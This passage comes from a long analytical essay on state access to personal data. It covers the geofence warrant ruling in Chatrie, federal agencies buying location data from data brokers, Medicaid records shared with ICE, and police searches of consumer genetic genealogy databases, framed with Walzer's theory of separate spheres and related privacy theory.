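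Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the Court should not have taken the case. He reasoned that the evidence would almost certainly remain admissible because the officers had acted in good faith, and that nobody could repeat the procedure because Google had moved Location History from its servers to users' devices in July 2025. On the main question, he argued that Chatrie had given Google the data for its own commercial use, as Miller had done with his bank, and that two hours of data around a credit union was very different from the 127 days in *Carpenter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and the decision to hear the case, but agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that he had voluntarily disclosed.

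Alito's best point is about bank records, which the police can still obtain without a warrant. Card payments can show which clinics, churches and political groups someone pays, and living without a card is nearly as hard as living without a phone. Gorsuch also asked why location data is not "truly shared" when a bank record is. The majority did not overrule *Miller* and did not really explain which records now require a warrant.

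This difficulty resembles Dworkin's objection to Walzer. A court that asks what society accepts as private is looking for a shared understanding, much as Walzer did. Gorsuch complained that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they ought to expect, and that judges are badly placed to answer either question. His method relies on contracts and property statutes, which avoids the problem but lets a company weaken a user's protection by rewriting its terms.

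The Supreme Court sent two questions back to the appeals court, including whether the warrant showed probable cause and gave a precise enough description at each step. The warrant said only that officers would attempt to narrow the list, without giving criteria. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps failed. Officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users and cut the number to nine only because Google insisted, so the company protected bystanders better than the magistrate did. Even then, the data on three of the nine showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

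The other matter was the good-faith exception, which NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects to defeat Chatrie's appeal. The ruling still affects other companies that keep location data. Starbucks's apps, for example, collect customers' precise locations, and the same article concludes that the police would normally need a valid warrant to get that data. It is still unclear whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, described such warrants as categorically prohibited.

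### Buying location data

Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main ways that brokers get location data from phones. A broker may pay the developer of a weather app or a game to include code that collects the phone's position whenever the app has access to it. The broker can also bid in the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a user sees. The auction request can contain the phone's coordinates and advertising identifier, and bidders may collect these even if they lose. The identifier does not name the phone's owner, but a phone that spends every night at the driver's address is probably hers.

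Other brokers combine data from many such collectors. Gravy Analytics sold mainly to commercial customers, while its subsidiary Venntel became a main supplier to federal agencies. Both Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought from Venntel. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union published records of those purchases, which contained hundreds of thousands of location points. These were a small fraction of what the agency could get.

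On 18 March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel did not commit, and confirmed that the bureau buys "commercially available information", which he said had produced valuable intelligence. The Washington Times (2026) interpreted this as an admission about location data that reversed what the previous director had told Congress in 2023. FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI* (2026) reports an FBI spokesperson's statement that Patel had not said the bureau was buying location data. The statement is literally correct, but Wyden had asked about location data.

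*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that the government had compelled a company to produce. Agencies can therefore argue that buying data is different because the seller is willing. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Defense Intelligence Agency has taken the position that *Carpenter* does not require a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence purposes.

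*Chatrie* makes that argument harder to defend. If two hours of movements are private, and a user doesn't give up that privacy by switching on an app, it is odd that police should need no warrant to buy two years of the same data. But Kagan wrote about police who "demand" information, and the Fourth Amendment does not restrict what private companies sell to one another. Gorsuch's approach could support either side. If the driver's location data is her property, an app has no more right to sell it than a valet has to sell her car, unless she agreed to terms allowing the sale.

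The public also knows little about these purchases. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the commercial data that intelligence agencies buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require law enforcement agencies to report their purchases too.

### Bills in Congress

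The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a bipartisan Senate bill that Wyden supports, went to the Judiciary Committee in March. According to a summary from the office of Rep. Lofgren, one of its sponsors, it would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data, though FedScoop describes the ban as applying to purchases without a warrant. An earlier bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, had stalled. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* mentions a rival proposal from Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee that also deals with data brokers. Congress had enacted none of these by late 2026.

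The purchase ban has become tied to a separate dispute. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies, including messages Americans send them. Reformers hoped to make the ban a condition of renewing Section 702, which was due to expire in 2026. Congress instead passed short extensions and then let it lapse on 12 June. Existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, so the lapse put less pressure on either side than one might expect (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

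Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress meets, by attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicted that a renewal next year would be "very different" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Whether the defence bill would include the renewal was still undecided on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters of the purchase ban had hoped to attach it to the renewal bill, and they would lose that chance if Section 702 were renewed without reforms.

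### Money in place of a reason

In Walzer's theory, the purchases are wrong because they let money obtain a good that belongs to the sphere of criminal justice. In that sphere, the police must show a judge that they suspect a crime before they get access to someone's movements, but an agency that buys the same data needs only a budget. The remedy would be a blocked exchange, meaning a ban on such purchases. Walzer listed criminal justice among the things that money should not buy, though he was thinking mainly of bribes to judges and juries.

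This case is unusual because the buyer is the state, and no rich citizen gains anything when an agency pays Venntel. The agency already has the power to investigate, and the purchase frees it from a limit on that power. The agency resembles Pascal's tyrant, who wants power outside his own sphere, more than it resembles a voter who sells a vote.

Police also routinely buy information with little objection, for example by paying informers, commissioning laboratory tests and subscribing to newspapers. A rule against paying for information in investigations would forbid all of these, so the blocked exchange has to be narrower, covering only information that the police would otherwise need a warrant to get. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology illustrated this with agents who pay a landlord for the key to a tenant's flat. Nobody would accept that the payment entitled them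 to enter. The comparison works only if location data is protected like a flat. *Chatrie* supports that premise but did not decide whether it holds for data on sale.

Senator Tom Cotton made the government's case at the March hearing. He argued that the FBI should be able to buy any data that others can buy, especially if it helps to find a child molester or a cartel leader. He compared the data to rubbish left on the kerb, which the Supreme Court let the police search in a 1988 case. His argument rests on a single principle, that the police should have the same access as any other buyer. It has some force, because it would be strange if an advertising company could know where a murderer's phone had been and a detective could not.

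The comparison with rubbish is weak. People who put a bag on the kerb know they have thrown it away, but someone checking the weather on her phone hasn't knowingly discarded a record of her movements. She has probably locked the phone with a passcode, as Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute pointed out to FedScoop. It is also doubtful that "any other person" can buy the same data, since the agencies have a supplier that specialises in selling to them.

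A better reply accepts that anyone can buy the data but distinguishes buyers by what they can do with it. Eddington remarked that a car rental company can't send armed agents to break down someone's door. A detective who draws the wrong conclusion from the driver's movements may arrest her, while an advertiser who makes the same mistake shows her an irrelevant advertisement. This explains why the state should have to justify access that a private firm can buy. It doesn't show that private firms should have the data. Laperruque called their access a second problem, which doesn't cancel the first.

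### What purpose limitation would do

The common default would stop many of these sales without a rule specific to criminal justice. A weather app collects the driver's position to forecast her weather. Selling that position to a broker, who sells it to an agency, serves a different and incompatible purpose, so the sale would need her consent or legal authority. The agency, stalkers and insurers would then have less location data to buy.

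Maryland is trying something close to this with its general privacy law, one of the strictest in the country, which bans the sale of sensitive data, including precise location. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports campaigners' allegations that brokers are breaking the law by selling data to police and immigration agencies. At the federal level, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one in June 2026 for the Federal Communications Commission in its effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, according to Techdirt.

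One weakness of the default here is the gap Nissenbaum pointed out. A company's terms can name a purpose as broad as sharing data with partners and public authorities. A ban like Maryland's avoids this, but only because legislators singled out certain kinds of data.

The default's other weakness is its exception for disclosures authorized by law. Prosecutors obtained Carpenter's records with court orders under a statute, so the default would have allowed the transfer. Without the statute, the default would have blocked it, but the default does not specify what a proper statute should require. The Supreme Court objected that the statute required only reasonable grounds, which fell short of probable cause. A rule about purposes sets no standard of proof and does not require a judge.

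A legislator could still justify requiring a warrant with van den Hoven's argument from harm. The more damage a recipient can do with a record, the stricter the check should be before it gets access, and no recipient can do more damage than one that can imprison people. This principle would apply equally to immigration officers and to social workers who can remove children from their parents. It looks like a good argument for prior review by an independent person.

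Weighing harms gives a weaker argument for requiring suspicion. Someone who does so might decide that buying everyone's location data is worthwhile if it catches enough murderers, since most people in the data will never notice. The probable cause requirement rules out that calculation, because officers need a reason to expect evidence in the particular place they search, however many crimes a general search would solve. Criminal justice seems to contribute a principle of its own here. Geofence warrants are a hard case for that principle, though. The police had good reason to think that the robber's phone was in the circle, but no reason to suspect any one of the 19 users when they asked for the data. Searches of genetic databases raise the same difficulty.

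### Police access to company data in the European Union

European Union data protection law applies to the police whether they demand data or buy it. If a force bought the driver's movements from a broker, national law based on the Law Enforcement Directive would require the purchase to have a legal basis and be necessary for a police task. The broker would need its own legal ground under the GDPR to sell the data, and consent to the use of location data for a weather forecast would be unlikely to provide one. An American agency, by contrast, may avoid needing a warrant by buying the data.

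The strictest European rules cover data held by phone companies. In *Prokuratuur*, an Estonian theft case decided in March 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that investigators may access location data that reveals someone's private life only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security. A court or an independent administrative body must normally approve the request first, and a prosecutor who directs the investigation does not count as independent. The Court applied these limits however short the period the data covers, and Kagan took the same position on duration five years later.

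European and American judges differ on two points. An American magistrate can issue a warrant for location data in a minor case if the officers have probable cause, whereas European law requires a serious crime. The Court of Justice has also held that, as a general rule, investigators may see only the data of people suspected of involvement in such a crime. A request for location data from every phone near a bank would be hard to fit within that rule, because most of the people it covers would be bystanders.

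European protection is less uniform for data held by companies other than phone companies. The Data Act's emergency power does not cover criminal investigations, so national laws govern how the police may get company data. No general EU rule requires a judge to approve a purchase from a data broker, and a vaguely worded police statute might permit one if the data is really necessary.

The Court of Justice derived its requirements from the rights to privacy and data protection and from a general test of proportionality, without needing a separate theory of criminal justice. But applying the test required ranking the public interest in an investigation, and the Court did this using the seriousness of the crime and the suspicion against the person, both of which come from criminal law.

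## Medicaid records passed to immigration enforcement

American agencies buy location data because private firms hold it. When another part of the government has a useful record, an agency may only need to ask for it. In 2025, immigration officers got access this way to records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

States run Medicaid and share its cost with the federal government. Applicants give their income, address, date of birth and citizenship or immigration status, and a Social Security number if they have one. Relatives who live with them but aren't applying don't have to disclose their own immigration status. According to California's *Statement from the Department of Health Care Services*, states must send identifying details of every member to a national database each month. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency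 of the federal health department, maintains the database.

People who are in the country unlawfully cannot enrol in full federal Medicaid, but many of them still appear in its files. Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) mentions two reasons: emergency Medicaid pays hospitals to treat people who meet the other requirements, whatever their immigration status, and some states pay for wider cover themselves. For example, a woman in California who has overstayed her visa might apply for Medicaid for her son, who is a citizen, and later break her leg and have emergency Medicaid pay the hospital. The database would then have a record for each of them with the same address.

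The government had told families like this one that applying was safe. Since at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had had a policy of not using applicants' information to enforce immigration law, and the government told immigrant families about it on the federal health insurance website. CMS stated on its site that it used patients' personal information only to run its health programmes.

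### The transfers and the lawsuit

In May 2025 CMS began auditing states' Medicaid data to check that federal money was not paying for ineligible immigrants, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. In June it passed enrolment data to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE. Fox News reported that Medicaid officials had tried to stop the transfer and that advisers to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., overruled them. An agreement in July gave DHS daily access to the personal data of 79 million enrollees. The government did not announce the June transfer or the July agreement.

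Twenty states sued on 1 July, and Kentucky and Wisconsin joined them in August. On 12 August Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred ICE from using the plaintiff states' data for immigration enforcement. He saw nothing categorically unlawful in the sharing. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) rests mainly on American administrative law and has little to do with medical privacy. An agency must give reasons when it changes a policy, and fuller ones when people have relied on the old policy. The agencies had apparently not considered how the change would affect Medicaid, or whether ICE could manage with the addresses of people in the country unlawfully instead of everyone's files.

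The agencies then wrote down their reasons, and the judge found them mostly sufficient. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) of 29 December has the same title as the August ruling. It allows CMS to share only citizenship status, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number, and only for people who are not lawfully residing in the United States. CMS may not share medical information or the records of citizens and lawful permanent residents. If it can't separate the permitted data from the rest, it may not share any.

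The order covers only the 22 states that sued. An enrollee in Texas or Florida has no protection from it.

### Who counts as lawfully resident

The two sides then disagreed about whose records the order protected. The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes the government's replies to the states' questions. In February the government's lawyers wrote that a visa or green card did not settle whether someone was legally present, because even a green card holder could face removal. They also wrote that ICE based its requests on removal cases it was already pursuing. Weeks later they said that CMS had supplied data on people the database listed as non-citizens, a far larger group than the people in those removal cases.

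Adlin (2026) reports in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* that the government agreed in April to stop using the 22 states' data until Judge Chhabria clarified his order. In late May Chhabria paused the sharing after officials admitted that CMS had sent ICE more data than the order allowed. One file, sent on 7 January, held data on millions of people, including legal residents.

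ICE was supposed to delete that file. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports problems disclosed in July. CMS had accidentally sent the same file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. A day after deleting it, ICE found that about six of its staff still had copies of the January version. ICE had also passed the data to Palantir, a data analysis company, which confirmed it had deleted the data. An ICE official conceded that the agency could not easily be sure it had found every copy.

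It is unclear how much ICE has used the records. Fortune (2026) repeated a report by the news site 404 Media that a Palantir tool called ELITE uses Medicaid data to map possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be current. The government's lawyers told the states in February and March that ICE had not loaded the data into any system its officers used. These accounts may both be true, since the states complained that the lawyers' assurances left out data from before the December order. The National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group, sued in April for records that would show what CMS had shared.

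On 3 September 2026 Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The government had wanted the data of nearly everyone without permanent status. Chhabria was sceptical about including people with Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants to nationals of countries in crisis, and those with deferred action, which defers deportation for some people who arrived as children. He told the two sides to agree on terms for these groups. The lawsuit has not reached a final judgment.

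### What each side relied on

The government's strongest legal ground is an immigration statute under which information in any federal agency's records about the identity and location of aliens "shall be made available" to the immigration authorities on request. Judge Chhabria thought Congress could hardly have been clearer. The states cited several laws that restrict disclosure, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Medicaid law, for example, limits the use of enrollees' data to purposes directly connected with running the programme. But the Social Security Act allows disclosures that other federal laws provide for, and he held that the immigration statute was such a law.

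Medicaid law therefore has the same structure as the common default. The default permits the transfer only because of the immigration statute. CMS collected the woman's address to pay for her leg and had said so publicly, so the default would otherwise have barred the transfer.

A second ground for sharing the records was programme integrity, meaning that the government must ensure it pays only for people who qualify. This is one of Medicaid's own purposes, so it is compatible with the reason for collecting the data. But it supports sending information from DHS to CMS. To check whether an applicant qualifies, CMS needs DHS to confirm the applicant's immigration status, which DHS has long had a system for doing, and this check does not require CMS to tell ICE where patients live.

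The broadest ground was an executive order on "eliminating information silos", which President Trump signed on 20 March 2025. It directed agencies to give designated federal officials prompt access to all unclassified records, to remove their own barriers to sharing between agencies, and to seek full access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated aim was to find waste and fraud, which is reasonable, since two agencies that pay the same dead person's pension can discover this only by comparing their files. But the order treats boundaries between agencies as an inefficiency, whereas Trappenburg saw them as a protection against abuse. The order applies only as far as other law allows, so it could not have overridden a statute that kept Medicaid records separate.

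The states also argued that the federal government had changed the terms of a joint programme after they had signed up, which the Constitution's rules on federal spending may forbid. Judge Chhabria was somewhat sceptical of this argument. He deferred to ICE's conclusion that the reliance interests of people in the country unlawfully deserved "little to no weight". He had earlier doubted whether CMS could lawfully have kept the promise it made to many patients if DHS objected.

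### Membership

Most immigration enforcement is civil, so "health against criminal justice" does not describe the dispute well. Entering the country illegally is a crime, but remaining after a visa expires is not, and deportation is a civil proceeding. An ICE officer, not a judge, normally signs an ICE arrest warrant. The government can deport the woman without suspecting her of a crime, so the requirement of suspicion that criminal justice contributed in the case of phone records does not settle who may see her address.

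In the second chapter of *Spheres of Justice*, Walzer treated membership as a sphere of its own. He called it the primary good that people distribute to one another, since it determines who takes part in distributing everything else. He thought a political community may largely decide whom to admit, because it could not have a common life without that power. He made an exception for strangers in urgent need, whom a community should help if the burden is small. Emergency Medicaid fits this exception fairly well, since it pays to treat a non-member's broken leg without offering her membership.

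On this account ICE is enforcing a decision that the community is entitled to make, and its claim to the address is stronger than the bank's claim to the driver's blood test. But Walzer also required that anyone a state admits to live and work under its laws have the chance to become a citizen, and he compared citizens' rule over permanent guest workers to tyranny. Governments had invited those workers, so the argument does not apply directly to someone who overstayed a visa. It applies more easily the longer she has lived and paid taxes in the country while the authorities made little effort to remove her.

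Walzer's theory thus supports the state's right to decide who belongs, but doesn't show that the state may use hospital bills to do so. In *The Rights of Irregular Migrants* (2008), the philosopher Joseph Carens argued for a firewall between immigration enforcement and services such as emergency care, because a right to treatment is of little use to someone who risks deportation by using it. The firewall resembles a blocked exchange, since it stops a need for medicine from becoming a disadvantage in the sphere of membership. An opponent can reply that a state that may deport someone may surely look up her address, and that a firewall protects people from the consequences of breaking the law. This reply is less persuasive about the son, who has broken no law. The order protects his record, but it can't hide his address if his mother's record lists the same one.

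For families who fear immigration enforcement, the identity fields in a Medicaid record are more dangerous than the diagnoses. A leaked asthma diagnosis would do them little harm, but an address could bring officers to their door. Health privacy law usually treats diagnoses as the most sensitive information, and Judge Chhabria found it hard to imagine why ICE would need them. But an order that withholds clinical data and releases addresses protects the part of the record that matters less to these families.

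### Whether enforcement keeps people from care

Medicaid's purpose is to get care to people who can't afford it, so under the third layer of Nissenbaum's test it matters whether fear of ICE stops eligible people from enrolling.

*Inside the Refrigerator* (2014), by the economist Tara Watson, examined how Medicaid participation responded to changes in federal immigration enforcement across states and years around the 1996 welfare reform. When enforcement rose, the children of non-citizens became less likely to have Medicaid, even if the children were citizens and fully eligible. After the reform, participation fell sharply among non-citizens relative to citizens, and Watson attributed up to 75 per cent of this relative fall to increased enforcement. Families with healthy children reacted most, so the lost coverage probably meant less lost treatment than the figure suggests, although healthy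 children also need vaccinations and check-ups.

Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang's *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018) studies a later programme, Secure Communities, under which the federal government checked the immigration status of everyone whom local police arrested. The government introduced it in different counties at different times from 2008, so Alsan and Yang could compare places before and after it began. Among Hispanic citizens, whom ICE cannot deport, food stamp use and sign-ups for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act fell significantly, especially in households that also included non-citizens. Hispanic households in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with ICE, hardly reacted.

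Both studies are well designed, but they measured the effects of enforcement in general and did not isolate the effect of sharing health records. The insurance result suggests that a privacy rule may not be enough. ICE published its promise not to use health insurance data in October 2013, just as the new insurance went on sale, and people in the affected areas still signed up less. Keeping Medicaid records from ICE might therefore reassure fewer families than the states hope while arrests continue. But enrolment might have fallen further without the promise.

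Surveys and enrolment figures from the first Trump administration also suggest that fear keeps immigrant families from using benefits. In 2018, when the government planned to count more benefits against people applying for green cards, an Urban Institute survey found that about one in seven adults in immigrant families, and about one in five in low-income immigrant families, said they or a relative had avoided a benefit for fear of losing a future green card. A Migration Policy Institute study by Randy Capps and colleagues, cited in the National Health Law Program's brief supporting the states (2025), found that benefit use fell about twice as fast among non-citizens as among citizens between 2016 and 2019. Those families feared that using a benefit would count against them, which is different from fearing that ICE would learn their address.

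Evidence on the 2025 transfers is thinner. State Medicaid officials and health care providers said in sworn statements that people were leaving the programme and avoiding emergency and preventive care, but they made those statements for a lawsuit whose outcome they had an interest in. *Louisiana’s Reporting Law Chills Immigrant Medicaid Applications* (Parker, 2026) found that a state reporting law was keeping immigrants and their children from Medicaid even when they qualified. The article is journalism and does not estimate how many families stayed away.

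Better estimates will be hard to get. Researchers could compare the 22 states with the others, but the 22 are mostly Democratic-led and differ in what they offer immigrants, and many enrollees may not know whether the order covers them. Congress also ended eligibility for many refugees and other lawful immigrants from 1 October 2026. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to leave 100,000 more immigrants uninsured by 2034, but *US Poised To Boot Legal Immigrants From Medicaid* (Galewitz, Jones and Boyd-Barrett, 2026) reports a survey of nine states that found far more at imminent risk. A fall in enrolment after that date will include both people who are afraid and people who no longer qualify.

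Courts need this evidence for the narrower purpose of deciding whether a plaintiff has shown that it will suffer the irreparable harm required for an injunction. Chhabria accepted that the states had. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that, in a separate case, nonprofits failed to show such harm for people receiving other aid from the health department, and the judge refused to block a plan to share their information with DHS.

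The studies support the claim that the rules governing an institution's records affect whether it can do its job, even for citizens not covered by the rules on immigrants. But they don't show that medicine needs its own principle, since other institutions also depend on people telling them the truth. American law bars the Census Bureau from passing individual answers to other agencies for a similar reason, and the census has nothing to do with need. A legislature could adopt one general rule that agencies which rely on people's candour may not share their files with agencies that punish or deport.

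The studies also cannot show that the transfer was unjust. Someone who puts immigration law first can accept every figure and still think the lost enrolment was justified. Someone who thinks the government should keep its promises would object even if nobody had left Medicaid, because the woman gave her address relying on an official assurance. The same objection would apply to non-medical records.

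### What hospitals may tell the police

Federal privacy rules under HIPAA allow a hospital to give patients' information to the police in certain listed situations, but do not require it to. The hospital may comply with a court order, a judge's warrant or a grand jury subpoena. It may also answer an administrative request, which an agency can issue without a judge, if the information is relevant to a legitimate inquiry, the request is specific and limited, and anonymous data would not be enough. The hospital may also share information about victims of crime, usually only if they agree, and about crimes committed in the hospital.

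A looser rule applies when officers are trying to find a suspect, a fugitive, a witness or a missing person. An officer's request alone then allows the hospital to disclose the person's name, address, date and place of birth, Social Security number, blood type, type of injury and time of treatment. The rule does not allow it to disclose DNA or the results of tests on body fluids.

The officer who attended the crash would get little from the looser rule, because he already knows who the driver is and where she lives. He wants her blood alcohol level, and to get it he needs one of the formal routes or a state law that makes hospitals report it. HIPAA and Chhabria's order both separate identity from clinical facts, which suits the driver's case well but suits the woman with the broken leg badly.

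HIPAA does not distinguish between crime and immigration either. Its definition of a law enforcement official includes anyone with legal power to investigate or bring civil proceedings over a breach of the law. Chhabria cited the police exception as permitting disclosure to ICE but did not work through its conditions. Most of those conditions are written for requests about a particular person or inquiry, whereas CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people. A hospital clerk who receives a request about one patient can at least ask what it is for. For the national database, only Medicaid officials were in a position to ask, and Kennedy's advisers overruled them.

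## Consumer genetic databases searched by the police

The Medicaid file on the woman who had overstayed her visa also revealed her son's address. DNA exposes far more relatives, because people share stretches of it with cousins they have never met. Suppose a cousin of the driver from the crash pays a company to test his saliva to learn where the family came from. The company holds the resulting file, which may also show that he carries a variant linked to hereditary iron overload. That condition can damage the liver, so the driver's doctor might find the file useful. If another relative once left blood at the scene of a murder, the same file could help detectives identify that person.

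### Finding a suspect through relatives

American police have a national DNA database, CODIS. Each profile records about twenty places in the genome where a short sequence repeats a different number of times in different people. That is enough to tell two people apart, but too little to recognise a distant cousin, so a search normally succeeds only if the offender's own profile is already on file. Investigators who search consumer databases don't need an exact match, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts.

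To prepare crime-scene DNA for a search of a consumer genetic database, a laboratory reads between 600,000 and a million single-letter positions in it, according to *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics*, a 2025 review. Consumer companies test similar positions, so investigators can upload the result to a genealogy site much as a customer would. The site's software looks for long stretches of DNA that two people both inherited from the same ancestor. A greater total length indicates a closer relationship. Third cousins, who have great-great-grandparents in common, share less than 1 per cent of their DNA on average.

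Suppose the search finds two people who each look like a third cousin of the killer. Genealogists use census entries, marriage certificates and obituaries to trace both families back to a couple who are ancestors of both. They then search that couple's descendants for someone of the right sex and age who lived near the crimes. If they find a man who fits, detectives collect his DNA, often from something he has thrown away, and compare its repeats with those in the crime-scene sample. The family tree is only a lead until this comparison shows whether the DNA matches. *FIGGsolver*, a 2026 paper on speeding up the process, describes the genealogy as the main bottleneck.

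The method became famous in April 2018, when police in California arrested Joseph James DeAngelo, a former police officer, as the Golden State Killer, who had committed rapes and murders across the state in the 1970s and 1980s. Detectives had uploaded a DNA profile from a preserved sample to GEDmatch, a site where people can compare results from different testing companies. Route Fifty's *A DNA Database With 2% of The Population Can Be Used to Find Almost Anyone* (2018) recounts that one branch of the resulting family tree included DeAngelo. He later pleaded guilty. GEDmatch said that it had not directly given the police anything. The police had the same access as any other user, and *New DOJ Policy Gives Genealogy Website Users Weak Privacy Protections From Law Enforcement* notes that nothing regulated such searches at the time.

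### How many people the method can reach

In *Science* in October 2018, Yaniv Erlich, then chief science officer of the testing company MyHeritage, and colleagues estimated how many people the method could reach. They analysed 1.28 million profiles, mostly from MyHeritage customers. For an American of European descent, about 60 per cent of searches found a third cousin or closer relative. The rate was lower for other groups, because fewer of their members had taken the tests. The team also calculated that a database covering 2 per cent of a population would contain such a relative for nearly everyone in that population. For Americans of European descent, that means about 3 million profiles.

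Finding a third cousin still leaves hundreds of candidates, so Erlich and colleagues had to assume that the police knew something else about the person. According to Genomes2People's *Millions of Americans Could Be Identified* (2018), knowing where the person lived to within 100 miles rules out 57 per cent of the candidates, and knowing their age to within five years rules out 91 per cent of the rest. About 39 of every 1,000 candidates would remain, and the DNA shows the person's sex, which halves that number. Erlich and colleagues ended up with 16 or 17 people, few enough for detectives to investigate one by one.

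Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans* also describes a test of the method on a real person. Researchers took the published DNA of a woman who had volunteered anonymously for the 1000 Genomes Project, a catalogue of human genetic variation, and uploaded it to GEDmatch. The search found two distant cousins, one in North Dakota and one in Wyoming, and a day later the researchers had identified her. Someone who gives DNA to medical research can therefore be traced through a genealogy site they have never used.

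People who do this work for the police thought the study made identification look too easy. Ellen Greytak of Parabon NanoLabs, which had helped close at least a dozen cases that year, said, "The gulf between a match and identification is absolutely massive." Her colleague CeCe Moore listed adoptions, aliases, intermarriage and mistaken parentage among the obstacles, and pointed out that the woman's cousins had already worked out part of the family tree. Rori Rohlfs, a statistical geneticist who was not involved in the study, called its assumptions approximate but reasonable. The 60 per cent figure is best read as the share of searches that give genealogists a starting point, which is higher than the share they will solve.

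Consumer databases have grown a great deal since then. *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs* (Tjader, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 53 million people worldwide had agreed by 2025 to share their data for matching at five large companies, and a count of more than 1,600 publicised cases solved with the method. But the police may openly search only a few databases. One of them, GEDmatch, has about 2 million profiles, which is below Erlich's threshold of 3 million even before subtracting users who have not agreed to police searches.

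### Three attempts at an access rule

GEDmatch made the earliest change in 2019, when it limited police searches to users who had opted in. *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention* names GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA as the only consumer genealogy databases that permit police searches, and both let users choose whether to take part. Requiring consent can greatly reduce the number of profiles the police can search. *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search*, from the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy, gives the example of a site with 5 million customers, where the police can compare their sample only with the 100,000 who have consented.

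An opt-in setting is a company's promise and does not bind a court. In 2019 a Florida judge granted a detective a warrant to search all of GEDmatch, including the profiles of users who had not opted in.

The US Justice Department's interim policy, which took effect on 1 November 2019, was presented as a balance between solving violent crimes and protecting privacy. It recommends searching consumer genetic databases only for unsolved violent crimes where a CODIS search has failed. Investigators should secretly take DNA from a relative who is not a suspect only if asking for it would compromise the investigation, a rule that Utah has since put into law. The policy is guidance for the department's own agencies and those that use its money, so a local force that pays for its own search does not have to follow it.

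Maryland went further with a statute, the General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure §17–102*, which requires the police to get a court's authorization before they start a search. An officer must swear, with a prosecutor's approval, that the crime is a murder, a rape, another serious sexual offence or a continuing threat to the public, that the perpetrator probably left the sample, and that the official databases have failed to identify anyone. The police may use only sites that tell users about police searches and seek their consent. Nobody may examine the DNA for disease risks or psychological traits. When the case ends, the court orders everyone involved to destroy the samples and the genetic information. Unauthorized disclosure can lead to five years in prison, and anyone whose data is wrongfully collected, kept or disclosed can claim at least $5,000.

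The judge has less discretion than this suggests, because the court "shall" authorize any search that meets the criteria. The suspicion falls on whoever left the sample, who probably committed the crime, and the statute does not require suspicion of anyone in the database. In the Virginia geofence case, the police at least knew that the 19 phone users had been near the robbery, whereas the users of a genealogy site are connected to the crime only through a possible relative. Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 135 (House Bill 301)* (2025) eased the procedure slightly by making clear that investigators need not have exhausted every lead.

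### The sale of 23andMe

23andMe, one of the largest testing companies, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and the DNA data of more than 15 million customers was among its most valuable assets. The bidders in June were Regeneron, a drug company, and TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up the month before. According to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025), about 80 per cent of customers had agreed to let researchers use their data.

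The court appointed a privacy ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, who recommended that the buyer obtain each customer's consent before receiving any data. Richards thought a typical customer was very unlikely to have understood that the company could sell the data in a bankruptcy. The company's privacy statement had changed 22 times since 2007 and had not explicitly mentioned bankruptcy before June 2022. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah argued that their genetic privacy laws also required consent, as MedTech Dive reports.

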